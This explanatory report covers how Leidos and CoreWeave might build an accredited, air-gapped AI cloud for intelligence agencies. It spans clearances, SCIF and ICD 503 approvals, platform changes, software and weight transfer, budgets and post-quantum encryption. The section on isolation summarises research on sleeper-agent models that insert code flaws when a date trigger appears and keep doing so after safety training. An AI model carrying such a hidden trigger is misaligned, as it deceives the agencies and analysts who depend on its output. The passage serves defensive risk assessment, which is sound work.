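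A company's senior managers need clearances before the company can get its own. Everyone who handles classified material also needs one, and normally only US citizens qualify. Investigators check an applicant's finances, foreign contacts, criminal record and past conduct, and a first Top Secret clearance has often taken more than six months in recent years. A directive by ODNI (2008) adds eligibility rules for access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI).

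CoreWeave would have to work out how many of its engineers need to enter the building. Its commercial service depends on specialists who diagnose failures in large jobs, and it can't send them to inspect a machine that holds intelligence reports unless they have security clearances. Leidos could staff the site with its own cleared people and train them on CoreWeave's software. That would be quicker than clearing a whole support team, but a fault that only CoreWeave's best engineers understand might take days longer to fix.

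### One system, from design to authorization

Suppose an intelligence agency orders the 64-GPU cluster described earlier to fine-tune a model on Top Secret reports that contain SCI. Leidos holds the contract, and CoreWeave is its subcontractor. The contract states the highest classification involved and which compartments the staff will need. Leidos sponsors CoreWeave for a facility clearance. Background investigations of the staff also begin, and can continue while other people design the system.

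The designers and the agency first rate how much harm would follow if someone stole the data, altered it or made it unavailable. A standard from the Committee on National Security Systems turns the three ratings into a list of controls from the NIST catalogue. Microsoft explains in its guide to an earlier version of ICD 503 that the directive lets intelligence agencies use both sets of standards. The agency can then add its own controls, such as requiring a log of every time someone copies the model's weights.

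The ratings also determine who can approve the system. An agency's authorizing official may let a deputy make routine decisions, but ICD 503 forbids this when a breach could do severe or catastrophic harm. The theft of a model trained on Top Secret reports would probably cause that much harm. The authorizing official, who is normally the agency's chief information officer and must be a government employee, would then have to make the decision personally.

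Meanwhile, the partners need an accredited SCIF, a secure facility for sensitive compartmented information (SCI). ODNI's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), a directive known as ICD 705, requires one for all SCI. The partners can look for space in an existing SCIF or build their own. If they build, they must write a construction security plan that covers, among other things, who may work on the site, because a listening device hidden in a wall is very hard to find later.

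ODNI's *Standards for the Accreditation and Reciprocal Use of Sensitive Compartmented Information* (2010) lists what the accrediting official reviews, including a detailed checklist of the finished space, its operating procedures and its emergency plans. The official or a deputy inspects the site and may order a search for listening devices. A specialist also checks whether outsiders could pick up stray electronic signals from the equipment, a problem the government calls TEMPEST. The Society of American Military Engineers (SAME, 2024) says this specialist must be a government employee, and describes accreditation more as a series of approvals than as a single verdict.

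If the space falls short of a requirement, the accrediting official can ask for a waiver, but a different official has to grant it. A successful review ends with a letter that records the type of SCIF and any waivers. The type of storage the letter approves matters a lot for a data centre. In a room approved only for closed storage, staff lock SCI in safes when they leave. Servers that hold SCI day and night normally need a room approved for open storage, which has to meet stricter standards.

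Once the hardware is in place, the partners complete a security plan that assigns responsibility for each control. The building supplies the locks and alarms, CoreWeave's software might separate one user's jobs from another's, and the agency decides who gets an account. A security assessor then tests whether the controls work. On the traditional FedRAMP route, the cloud company hires the assessor, but under ICD 503 the authorizing official appoints one. That assessor may not also make the authorization decision.

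The authorizing official reads the results and then authorizes the system, authorizes it with conditions, or refuses, giving reasons in writing. A condition might limit the cluster to one compartment until the partners repair a fault in the audit log. Connecting the cluster to the agency's other systems may need a further written agreement. After that, the agency keeps monitoring the system for new flaws and threats, and a large enough change can require another review.

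The public record doesn't show how long the whole process would take, and the directives on SCIFs and on system risk set no deadline for either decision. The steps overlap, so the slowest one determines the finish date. If a suitable SCIF and cleared staff were already available, testing and authorization would probably take up most of the time, but constructing a new building could add years.

### What carries over to another site or agency

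Once CoreWeave had a facility clearance, it could use that clearance for other contracts at the same level. Its cleared staff could usually move between agencies too. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Guidance* covers a rule, updated in 2022, on agencies accepting each other's clearances, and a shared database of clearances called Scattered Castles.

SCIF accreditation covers a specific space, so a second data centre needs its own inspection and accreditation letter, even if it was built to identical plans. If a second agency wants to use the first data centre, ODNI's *ICS 705-1*, the standard for the physical construction of SCIFs, requires all intelligence agencies to accept a SCIF that one of them has accredited without waivers. The two agencies sign a co-use agreement, and the newcomer normally pays for any changes it needs. But after a major modification, the SCIF must be accredited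 again under current standards. Cutting through the walls to bring in power and cooling for GPUs could well count as a major modification, so using an old SCIF may save less time than expected.

Spangler and Adler argue in *Imperatives for Meeting Risk Management and Efficiencies Goals for Industry Classified Facilities* that the Department of War and the intelligence agencies fall well short of ICD 705's goals for accepting each other's SCIFs. They write from the perspective of industry, which pays for repeated inspections, but their complaint is plausible because an official who accepts someone else's inspection gets little credit for the savings and may be blamed for a leak.

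The authorization to operate is the hardest approval to reuse, because an authorizing official has to approve each system on each network and in each environment. If CoreWeave installed the same equipment separately for Secret and Top Secret data, it would need two authorizations. Test results are easier to reuse. ICD 503 requires an agency to accept another agency's assessment as far as practical, without further tests unless its own official considers them necessary. The agency should still test whatever differs in the new installation. For a close copy of an approved cluster, that might mean testing the new connections and user accounts but not the underlying software.

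A service shared by many intelligence agencies would have the widest reach. ODNI's chief information officer is the authorizing official for such services, but can delegate that role to the agency that provides the service. Leidos and CoreWeave have not said whether they want to build a shared service or a separate cluster for each agency, which would require more approvals.

Civilian agencies work in a similar way with FedRAMP. CMS, which runs the Medicare health insurance programme, lets its staff rely on an existing authorization. They still have to review the controls, check that the remaining risk is acceptable to CMS, and identify which safeguards they are responsible for and which the cloud company handles.

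### What an approval proves

When agencies reuse each other's reviews, one weak review can affect many agencies. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, 2026), a ProPublica investigation, describes such a case involving GCC High, a Microsoft cloud for sensitive unclassified data that includes email and the Teams meeting software. The Justice Department authorized GCC High in early 2020, and FedRAMP began its own review that April.

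FedRAMP's reviewers wanted Microsoft to provide diagrams showing how data travels between servers and where the system encrypts and decrypts it. They proposed starting with just the email service. According to former reviewers, Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail, but Microsoft never did. In October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP's acting head ended the talks and told Microsoft to start again if it still wanted approval.

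Microsoft objected, and the Justice Department sided with it. A new FedRAMP director reopened the case in 2024 with a new team, which finished reviewing only two of the many services. The team found basic problems with how Microsoft looked for flaws and how promptly it fixed them, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP approved GCC High anyway on 26 December 2024, four years and eight months after the review began. Several agencies already used it, and the team judged that refusing would disrupt them. The approval came with conditions and a cover report that warned of unknown risks.

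Microsoft disputes much of this account. Its negotiator, John Bergin, said FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams, so there was "always something missing". A spokesperson said the company found other ways to share the information, never received the team's critical findings and has since met the conditions of the approval. The Justice Department declined to comment.

The reporting also raises doubts about assessors whom the cloud company pays. A former reviewer said that two firms Microsoft had hired, Coalfire and Kratos, privately admitted that they couldn't get the information they needed. Coalfire didn't answer questions. Kratos stands by its assessment and denies that it would approve a product it couldn't fully examine. GSA said this payment arrangement creates no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet professional standards. It also said that FedRAMP's role is "not to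 determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies the information to decide.

GSA's answer describes the system fairly, but the system only works if agencies have the information and staff to use it. In 2025 Justice officials learned from ProPublica's reporting that Microsoft used engineers in China to service its government clouds, including GCC High, even though the department's rules barred foreign citizens from such work. Microsoft conceded that its written security plan hadn't mentioned the engineers, but said it had told Justice officials about them before 2020. It has since ended the practice.

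The reviewers complained that they could not tell whether GCC High was secure. An approval means that an authorized official accepted the risk, sometimes because too many people already depend on the product. It would be sensible for an agency considering the Leidos and CoreWeave service to insist on full diagrams before the first analysts start using it. The diagrams would have to show every place where a training job leaves a copy of the agency's reports.

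Classified systems have some protection against a repeat, because the government appoints the assessor. But ICD 503 encourages agencies to use assessments by contractors and other outside bodies if these follow equivalent standards. The directive also states that when one agency accepts a risk on a connected network, the others have in effect accepted it too.

### Where CoreWeave stands in December 2026

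CoreWeave has not announced a FedRAMP certificate, impact level or authorization to operate for its cloud. In October 2025 it announced its "intent" to enter the federal market and said it would pursue FedRAMP and other authorizations (CoreWeave, 2025). As of 5 December 2026, CoreWeave still stated on its federal web page that it "plans to enter the federal market" and was "aligning" its platform with FedRAMP.

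"Aligning" has no official meaning. FedRAMP uses the labels Ready, In Process and Certified, and CoreWeave claims none of them on its page. A service is Ready when an assessor has vouched for its security and FedRAMP has accepted the assessor's report. It is In Process when the company is actively working toward certification.

Outside evidence also makes it very probable that CoreWeave is uncertified. In July 2026 Spheron wrote that CoreWeave was still pursuing authorization and that no other neocloud had it. Spheron competes with CoreWeave, but it admits that it has no authorization itself. FedRAMP calls its online Marketplace the "authoritative place" to confirm a service's status, and CoreWeave was not among the dozens of products listed there as added in the 30 days to 22 November. That list would miss an earlier entry, but cloud companies tend to announce a certificate as soon as they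 get it, as Cloudflare and Perplexity did. CoreWeave may have begun the process, as nearly 100 products had under 20x by early November.

In early 2026, CoreWeave advertised for a *Federal Compliance, Security Technical Program Manager* to be a "founding member" of a new team that would lay the groundwork for federal certification. Candidates needed experience with FedRAMP, and the company preferred people who had also worked at Impact Levels 4 and 5. The advertisement did not ask for a security clearance or experience with SCI. At that point the company was preparing mainly for unclassified work, and the plan with Leidos to go straight to SCIFs came months later.

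It is unknown whether CoreWeave has a facility clearance. Its launch release, its federal page and the July release don't mention one, but federal rules bar contractors from advertising their facility clearances, so the omission is only weak evidence that CoreWeave lacks one.

CoreWeave has some government users. It told investors on a call in late 2025 that NASA was using its services at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (CoreWeave, 2025). It also cites the public-sector experience of Weights & Biases, a company it bought that makes software for tracking AI experiments. This gives CoreWeave people who know how agencies work, but this experience doesn't count towards an SCI authorization, because scientific computing for NASA can run on ordinary commercial machines.

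### Is clearance the real constraint?

The Next Web wrote that the partnership is constrained by clearance rather than chips, which is right for a small first system. If each GPU uses about two kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, the 64-GPU cluster needs around 128 kilowatts. CoreWeave's one gigawatt of active power is nearly 8,000 times as much. The company could find eight servers for an important new customer even when its near-term capacity was sold out, as Gerut reported in August, but it could not put SCI on them without a cleared building, cleared staff and an authorizing official's signature.

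The claim is weaker for a large training cluster. The 16,000 GPUs in the earlier estimate would need about 32 megawatts, and very few accredited buildings are likely to have that much power and cooling. CoreWeave would also have to divert that many chips from waiting customers or buy more. Obtaining the chips and electricity and completing the construction would take time, in addition to the time needed for approvals.

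Spheron reports that the big cloud companies have FedRAMP High approval but few dedicated GPUs to rent in their approved regions, often with waiting lists. Spheron benefits from making its rivals look short of capacity, and its evidence concerns unclassified data. Still, the report is consistent with James Mazol's complaint that the Department of War lacks secure computing, even though several approved companies already serve its classified networks. Approval lets a company install GPUs for secret work, but someone still has to pay for them and find space for them.

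Both explanations also depend on Leidos and CoreWeave having a customer. The companies can't get an SCI system authorized until an agency takes responsibility for it, and an agency has little reason to do that before it has decided to buy.

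## How would CoreWeave's platform have to change inside a sealed facility?

Most of CoreWeave's hardware could go into a sealed facility unchanged. The software and staff behind it are harder to move because the commercial service relies on the internet and on CoreWeave's own central systems. A site for sensitive compartmented information (SCI) would almost certainly be air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the public internet or to less secure networks. Leidos and CoreWeave have not published a design for such a site, but CoreWeave's technical documentation shows what they would have to replace, and other companies' air-gapped clouds give some idea of how.

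### What the commercial platform assumes

CoreWeave (2025) says one of its recent racks, the GB300 NVL72, holds 72 NVIDIA GPUs, 36 general-purpose processors and 18 data processing units (DPUs), which are small computers that sit between a server and the network. CoreWeave gives each customer whole servers, while many cloud companies divide a server among customers with a hypervisor, software that makes one machine work like several. Leaving out the hypervisor avoids losing speed to an extra layer of software. Kubernetes, an open-source program that assigns work to machines, runs directly on the hardware. CoreWeave manages the control plane, the part of Kubernetes that controls what runs where.

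The DPUs keep customers apart by running Nimbus, CoreWeave's own software, which filters and encrypts traffic on processors separate from the ones the customer uses. When a new server starts up, Nimbus connects it to an onboarding cluster inside CoreWeave. A controller in a separate management cluster later handles firmware upgrades and hardware checks. A sealed site would need its own copies of the control plane and both clusters. This is technically possible, since NVIDIA publishes a controller that manages bare servers from within a single site and also uses DPUs to isolate them.

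The network between the GPUs needs the least change. For its newest racks, called Vera Rubin, CoreWeave offers an Ethernet design that gives each GPU 1.6 terabits per second to the rest of the cluster. That traffic doesn't need to leave the building. The partners would have to keep the cables inside the accredited space, or protect them wherever they leave it.

A sealed site has to contain the whole data store, and the agency has to decide the store's size in advance. CoreWeave keeps training data in a large store that may be some distance from the GPUs, and a local cache copies the data closer so the chips don't have to wait. Many customers share the store, and NVIDIA says that DPUs separate them there too. CoreWeave also offers physically separate storage clusters for single customers, which are closer to what an agency needs.

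CoreWeave's scheduling software can move GPUs from training to inference when demand rises. It could do the same in a sealed site, but only with the GPUs already there. In a crisis, thousands of analysts might start querying models while a training job is running, so the agency should decide beforehand which work stops.

CoreWeave uses a system called Mission Control for monitoring and repair. It detects failing servers, starts replacing them, and can shut off the coolant to one rack without affecting neighbouring racks. The software could run locally, but people still have to use it. *ClusterMAX 2.0*, SemiAnalysis' rating of GPU clouds, describes how two CoreWeave operations teams use such tools to prepare machines for customers. A sealed facility would need staff with security clearances to do that work on site.

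The documentation and release notes of CoreWeave also reveal smaller connections to the outside.

| Part of the service | What it relies on now | What could replace it in an air-gapped site |
|---|---|---|
| Program packages, called container images | A proxy that fetches them from public libraries | A library inside the site, which staff fill with approved packages |
| Certificates that prove a server's identity | Let's Encrypt, a public internet service | A certificate authority inside the site |
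| Private access for administrators | Tailscale, which links computers over the internet | Terminals on the site's own network |
| Technical support | CoreWeave employees, whose access the customer can limit and audit | Cleared staff on site |
| Performance data and alerts | Links that can forward them elsewhere | Screens and alarms inside the site |

Each replacement is routine engineering. The greater danger is a connection nobody has listed, such as a program that checks its licence online once a month and stops working if it can't connect. The surest way to find these connections is to build an unclassified copy of the system, unplug it from the internet for several weeks and see what breaks.

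### Designs that already exist

CoreWeave's Omni, introduced in March 2026, puts the full CoreWeave cloud in a customer's own data centre. The customer owns the building and the hardware, and CoreWeave runs the system from day to day. This is close to the arrangement the Department of War wants for AI Arsenal, its planned programme of government-owned, contractor-operated data centres. But CoreWeave's description of Omni does not mention air-gapped use, and a site that CoreWeave manages from outside would not be air-gapped.

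Google has published more about its air-gapped cloud, a version of Google Distributed Cloud. The control software runs on site, and the system never needs to contact Google or the internet. Google separates operating the infrastructure from managing the platform and the applications on it. The infrastructure operator can be Google, the customer or another company. Leidos could take that role at a CoreWeave site.

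Microsoft's experience gives a rough idea of how long the work might take. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that the company had spent 18 months preparing an isolated cloud on which US intelligence agencies could use GPT-4. Microsoft already ran classified clouds when it began. CoreWeave has not announced that it runs any, so it probably would not finish sooner.

### How many GPUs would fit

Racks like the GB300 draw roughly 130 to 140 kilowatts, according to published figures. The example below assumes 132 kilowatts per rack and reserves a fifth of the site's power for cooling, storage and losses. The site sizes are illustrative because the partners have not announced any. For comparison, *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) put the company's active power at more than 1.7 gigawatts in the third quarter.

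| | 1-megawatt site | 5-megawatt site |
|---|---|---|
| Racks | 6 | 30 |
| GPUs | 432 | 2,160 |
| Heat from the racks | 792 kW | 3,960 kW |
| Heat that liquid carries away (about 85 per cent) | 673 kW | 3,366 kW |
| Heat left for air conditioning | 119 kW | 594 kW |
| Share of CoreWeave's active power | 0.06 per cent | 0.3 per cent |

The number of racks the small site can hold depends on how much power each one draws. At 140 kilowatts per rack, it would hold five instead of six. Newer racks may need even more power. If a Vera Rubin rack drew 200 kilowatts, only four would fit, although each GPU would do more work.

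Cooling could rule out many existing secure buildings. If the water warms by 10 degrees Celsius as it passes through the racks, the smaller site has to pump about 16 litres a second and the larger one about 80. Office SCIFs have no cooling system close to that capacity. The pipes also have to pass through walls that are part of the building's security, and the air conditioning still has to remove as much heat as dozens of domestic heaters produce.

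Even the small site would be useful. At the speed assumed in the earlier estimates, its 432 GPUs could fine-tune a model with 400 billion weights on a billion tokens in under four hours. In theory, they could also process about 78,000 long questions an hour. Training the same model from scratch would take more than six years at the small site and about 16 months at the larger one. GPUs in current racks are faster than those estimates assume, but even at twice the speed, the small site would need over three years.

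### Bringing in software and model weights

CoreWeave updates its platform often. It published 38 release notes in the first nine months of 2026, though some only announced new tutorials. A sealed facility can't take in updates at that pace because staff have to check everything that enters. It would probably take most updates in monthly or quarterly batches, and urgent security fixes separately.

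Data would enter through a cross-domain solution, an approved device or system that checks data and moves it between networks with different classification levels. One common component is a data diode, which has a light transmitter on one side of an optical fibre and only a receiver on the other, so nothing can come back along the same fibre. Because the receiver can't signal that data is missing, the sender adds extra data that the receiver can use to repair errors.

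Suppose CoreWeave repairs a flaw in its scheduling software. Staff outside first collect the new version and every other program it depends on, since the site can't download a missing piece later. They scan the files for malicious code, sign them with a private key, and compute a digest for each one, a short fingerprint of its contents. The cross-domain solution checks that the files are the expected types, scans them again and passes them through. Staff inside verify the signatures, compare the digests and put the files in the local library. They then install the update on a few servers, run a test job, and wait before updating the rest. If the test fails, they return to the previous version.

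CoreWeave already advises commercial customers to select packages by digest, because its proxy may otherwise deliver an old copy of a package labelled "latest". In a sealed facility, this practice also helps security, because a digest identifies exactly what an official approved.

Model weights are bulkier but take little time to move. A model with 400 billion weights at two bytes each is 800 gigabytes, which takes about 11 minutes to transfer over a link of 10 gigabits per second. Some file formats for weights can carry code that runs when someone opens the file, so the site should accept only formats that store nothing but numbers. A filter can check that the file holds the expected number of weights, but not how the model will behave.

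Sending anything out is harder because even an error log may contain a file name or part of an analyst's question, so a cleared person has to review it before CoreWeave's engineers outside can read it. Many faults will be impossible to explain without classified details. The engineers would then have to recreate the fault on an unclassified copy of the system, which is another reason to keep one.

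### Keeping users apart

CoreWeave's DPUs separate one customer from another. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with VPC OVN DPU service* (2025) documents a similar method for building private networks on bare servers. But an agency also has to separate its own analysts from one another, because they have access to different compartments of SCI.

The simplest approach is to give each compartment its own servers. If a six-rack site served three compartments equally, each would have two racks, and none could use another's idle GPUs. Sharing servers makes better use of the hardware, but before a server moves to another compartment, the operators have to clear its GPU memory and local drives, restart it from a clean copy of its software, check its firmware and connect it to the new compartment's network. They also have to clear the storage cache, which may still hold copies of reports.

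SemiAnalysis notes that virtual machines are quicker to set up and remove than bare servers, whose operating system has to change between customers. CoreWeave does not use a hypervisor, so each switch between customers takes longer. But it describes its servers as "stateless", which generally means that they keep no lasting settings, and this makes a clean restart easier.

CoreWeave added group-based access rules for stored files in July 2026, and an agency could create a group for each compartment. Access is harder to control with fine-tuned models, because a model trained on two compartments may reveal material from either one to any user. The agency can restrict the model to people cleared for all its training data, or use retrieval instead of fine-tuning so that the material never enters the weights.

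### Replacing parts that may hold secrets

Hardware faults often interrupt jobs on large clusters. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) records 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, most of them due to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. At the same rate per GPU, a job using all 432 GPUs at the smaller site would stop about every five days, and one using 2,160 GPUs would stop about once a day.

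At an ordinary data centre, a technician replaces a failed part and sends it back to the manufacturer. In a sealed facility, the technician needs a clearance or an escort, and the part may have to stay. A solid-state drive can retain data after someone deletes it. To destroy such a drive, the National Security Agency (NSA), which sets many of the technical security rules for classified systems, requires grinding it into particles about two millimetres across. Encrypting the drives helps protect the data if one goes missing, but the agency may still insist on destroying them.

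It is less clear whether a GPU board can leave the facility. Its main memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, but the board also has chips that keep firmware without power, so a security officer has to decide. If the board has to stay, the manufacturer can't examine the fault, and the usual warranty exchange may not apply. The contract therefore has to specify who pays for parts the site can't return. The site also needs more spares than a commercial one because inspections may delay deliveries.

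### Keeping a field unit up to date

In its release with Leidos, CoreWeave promises a connection to "disconnected" units but does not describe how it would work. Before a ship sails, for example, staff could load its computer with the smaller version of the model and the reports the crew is likely to need.

The size of the model matters most once the ship depends on a satellite. Over a link of 10 megabits per second, the full 800-gigabyte model would take more than seven days to arrive. A model with eight billion weights, compressed to half a byte each, is four gigabytes and would take just under an hour. The central site can often send even less by fine-tuning a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, and leaving the main model unchanged. A 100-megabyte adapter would take 80 seconds.

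When the link returns, the ship's computer reports which versions it has, and the central site sends only what has changed. The transfer must be able to resume after an interruption. The ship then checks the signature, runs a short test and keeps the old version in case the new one fails. If the ship's network has a different classification from the central one, the exchange must also pass through a cross-domain solution.

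Updates sent from the field can conflict with records at the central site. The crew may have recorded a missile launcher as destroyed while analysts at headquarters recorded it as moved. If the software kept only the latest entry, it might discard the correct one, so it should keep both and ask a person to decide. The central site should also check field reports before training models on them, because an enemy who had captured the equipment could send false ones.

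If headquarters withdraws someone's access while a ship is offline, the ship's computer will still let that person log in. The agency can make access expire after a few days without contact, but a long loss of signal could then lock out the whole crew. A longer limit is reasonable on a ship, where outsiders can't easily reach the computer. A vehicle near the front line needs a shorter limit, along with encrypted drives and a quick way to erase the key.

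### What isolation protects and what it leaves open

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels according to the attackers a developer could probably stop. Level 1 covers amateurs, Level 2 covers professionals who look for easy targets, and Level 3 covers criminal groups and insiders. Level 4 covers the routine operations of the most capable state hackers, and Level 5 covers their highest-priority operations. For Level 5, RAND's recommendations include completely isolated networks and physical limits on how fast data can leave.

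An SCI facility would have the isolation from the start, which most AI developers lack. This would block the most common kind of theft, in which someone breaks in over the internet and copies the weights. Limiting how fast data can leave would also give the operators time to notice a theft. At one megabit per second, an 800-gigabyte model would take 74 days to copy out. But RAND's levels also depend on how well an organisation controls its staff, suppliers and hardware, so an air gap alone does not put a site at Level 5.

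People inside the facility remain a risk. Jack Teixeira, who maintained computer systems for the Air National Guard, had a Top Secret clearance and posted classified documents online in 2022 and 2023. A model's full weights fit on a pocket-sized drive. Sensible precautions are to disable the servers' ports, require two people for any copy, and record each copy in a log that neither of them can alter. An AI lab that licenses its model to the site should also ask for these precautions, because it could no longer monitor its own weights.

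Attackers can also get in through suppliers. In 2020 they hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, a maker of network software, and about 18,000 customers received it with a valid signature. That code needed instructions sent over the internet, so it would not have worked behind an air gap. The Stuxnet malware, which researchers discovered in 2010, needed no instructions and damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site that had no internet connection. It probably arrived on a USB drive. Testing each update first on an unclassified copy of the platform would catch some malicious code, but not code that waits for a particular date or machine.

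A tampered model is harder still to detect. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived later safety training. Someone who altered a model before delivery could choose a trigger that no tester would think to try. A matching digest proves only that the weights are the ones the developer sent. An agency can lower the risk by asking how the developer protected the training process and by requiring an independent check before any model acts.

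### The December call for new encryption

On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum encryption. This encryption should resist a future quantum computer, which could break much of the public-key encryption now in use. Foreign states are already storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, according to NSA (2026). The agency also cited recent discoveries by AI companies that affect the security of some current systems.

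*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027. No agency is known to have ordered the service Leidos and CoreWeave plan to offer, so any order will almost certainly come under this rule. The civilian plan in OMB's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) does not apply to national security systems. For military customers, the Department of War's *DoW PQC Strategy* also requires that, with some exceptions, every system support post-quantum encryption or have begun to be phased out by the end of 2030, and use it by the end of 2031.

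The required methods make up the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0. Stern (2026) lists AES-256 for encrypting data, ML-KEM-1024 for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA-87 for digital signatures. Many systems already use AES-256, so the main changes are to key agreement and signatures. An air-gapped site still needs these methods to protect its links to field units and other buildings, and to verify that updates can be trusted.

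Firmware needs attention first. When a server starts, it checks its firmware's signature using a key or method that the manufacturer may have built permanently into the chip. The NSA warns that such parts can be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, so the owner may have to replace the hardware. Many components in a CoreWeave rack have their own firmware, including GPUs, DPUs and network switches. CoreWeave does not mention quantum-resistant firmware signatures in its description of its Vera Rubin racks. An agency should require proof of them for every component before it orders a rack, since older stock could be expensive to correct.

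Otto connects the NSA's call to research in which Anthropic weakened the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA without breaking either. The link is uncertain, because the NSA did not name the affected systems in its release and is telling agencies to adopt both methods faster. Otto quotes a joint statement in which the NSA and two other US government bodies said the recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to encryption now in use.

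The research on ML-KEM and ML-DSA is still a reason to make the encryption easy to replace. The NSA wants systems to have enough memory and processing power for future methods, a requirement that a GPU cluster can meet more easily than a field radio. For firmware, Stern's list also includes two signature methods, LMS and XMSS, that rest on different mathematics from ML-DSA. With either method, the servers could still verify their firmware even if someone later broke ML-DSA.

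## How do agencies buy classified AI computing, and from whom?

To use classified AI computing, an agency needs money from Congress, a contract that covers the service, and an order under that contract. None of these is publicly known to exist for the Leidos and CoreWeave cloud. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle hold the main contracts and already run classified clouds. The Department of War asked for $46 billion for AI computing in fiscal 2027, but it put all of it in a separate bill that Congress is now very unlikely to pass.

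### From appropriation to order

Congress appropriates money for particular purposes, which limit what an agency can buy with it. Procurement money buys equipment, such as GPUs. Operations and maintenance money covers running costs and services, including most cloud rental. War on the Rocks notes that the military buys most of its commanders' AI software with operations money, so the software competes with training and maintenance for funding. A rented AI cloud would probably compete for the same money.

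The agency then needs a contract vehicle, a standing agreement that sets out the suppliers, the services they may sell and the terms. Most vehicles have a ceiling, the most that agencies may order in total, but agencies don't have to spend that much. Spending begins with a task order, which specifies one service, its price and its duration.

Suppose a Navy office wants GPUs for a year to sort sonar recordings. It writes down what it needs, confirms that it has operations money, and orders from a company on the military's main cloud contract. The Department of the Navy has tried to speed this up by having one office, Neptune, place task orders with all four companies on the contract, which other Navy offices then buy through.

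Agencies normally have to commit operations money within one financial year, so they tend to order a year of service with options to extend it. CoreWeave's largest commercial customers commit for several years, so the company knows who will pay for the chips before it installs them. If an agency left after one year, CoreWeave or Leidos could end up with GPUs in a sealed building that few other customers could use. The companies would have to charge more to cover that risk or persuade the government to buy the hardware.

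### The $46 billion request

In April 2026 the Department of War asked Congress for $1.45 trillion for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) includes $46.0 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure". In the overview, the department criticises the "fragmented, disconnected" GPU clusters that its organisations bought as the need arose. It wants shared computing instead, with regional centres in the United States and abroad.

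Most of the money would buy equipment, with $29.5 billion going to the Office of the Secretary and $4.2 billion to the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA). DISA would get another $12.3 billion for operations. The $29.5 billion is for AI Arsenal, a programme that James Mazol said in September was waiting for money. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* quotes a plan to build SCIF-accredited data centres at several sites and buy the first GPUs for them at the same time.

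Nearly three quarters of the $46 billion is therefore for equipment, which suits companies that build data centres or sell chips better than it suits CoreWeave, which rents them out. The department also planned to invest in "specific contractor owned contractor operated capabilities", which is what CoreWeave normally sells, but it gave no figure for that part.

CoreWeave and Leidos seem to have written their July release with this request in mind, though they did not mention it. The department had asked for "sovereign" infrastructure to replace "fragmented" clusters. Three months later, the companies offered "sovereign" cloud services and "potential solutions to unify fragmented AI infrastructure". Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* takes "sovereign" to mean computing that the government owns outright, but the department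 also applies the word to capacity that contractors own.

Other 2026 plans would also put more money into AI. The department requested $500 million more for the "Pace Setting Projects" in its new AI strategy, which are meant to speed up its use of AI. They include AI for cyber operations and intelligence reporting, both of which are on the companies' list of uses. The department also requested $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence" and classified the details. These documents are good evidence that the department's leaders want far more computing, but Congress will decide whether they can pay for it.

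### Where the money stands in December 2026

All $46 billion is part of a $350 billion request that the administration wanted Congress to pass through reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve certain tax and spending bills with a simple majority. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes in practice. Before the midterm elections, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon’s $350 Billion Reconciliation Request* explained that Republicans could pass the money this way without any Democratic votes, but only if they stayed united.

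Republicans in Congress did not unite behind a reconciliation bill to fund defence. Breaking Defense's *Munitions at risk?* reported that Congress had set up a reconciliation bill for immigration enforcement and left the defence request for later. Mitch McConnell, the Republican who chairs the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, called another reconciliation bill with defence money "really not an option", according to MeriTalk. In November, Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said that a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen". Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) also quotes Rogers as saying that any bill would have to be smaller and deal with the costs of Venezuela and Iran.

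The Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. Republicans will then be unable to pass a party-line bill, so they have only a few weeks left to try.

Some of the money could still arrive through the regular defence spending bill. In *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee moves nearly $69 billion, about a fifth of the $350 billion reconciliation request, into its bill of about $1.1 trillion. The committee's stated priorities include munitions, drones, missile defence and ships but not AI computing, though the list isn't exhaustive. The committee argues in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that progress depends on steady annual funding and that "one-time infusions of cash alone" won't achieve it. Lawrence (2026), in *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, reports that the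 committee thought reliance on reconciliation "threatens" the Golden Dome missile shield, and AI Arsenal relies on reconciliation too.

*Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, 2026) reports that the House version requires scrutiny of data centres proposed for military bases. This could be an obstacle, because bases are an obvious place to build secure data centres.

Neither bill is law. The government is running on a stopgap that Congress passed in early September, which expires on 11 December. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, thinks another stopgap is most likely. The White House has suggested that it last until 31 March, while some Democrats want it to end in February. A stopgap generally continues the previous year's spending and bars the military from starting new programmes, so AI Arsenal would need an exception. The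 White House has asked for exceptions for Golden Dome and other priorities, but Trapnell does not mention one for AI computing.

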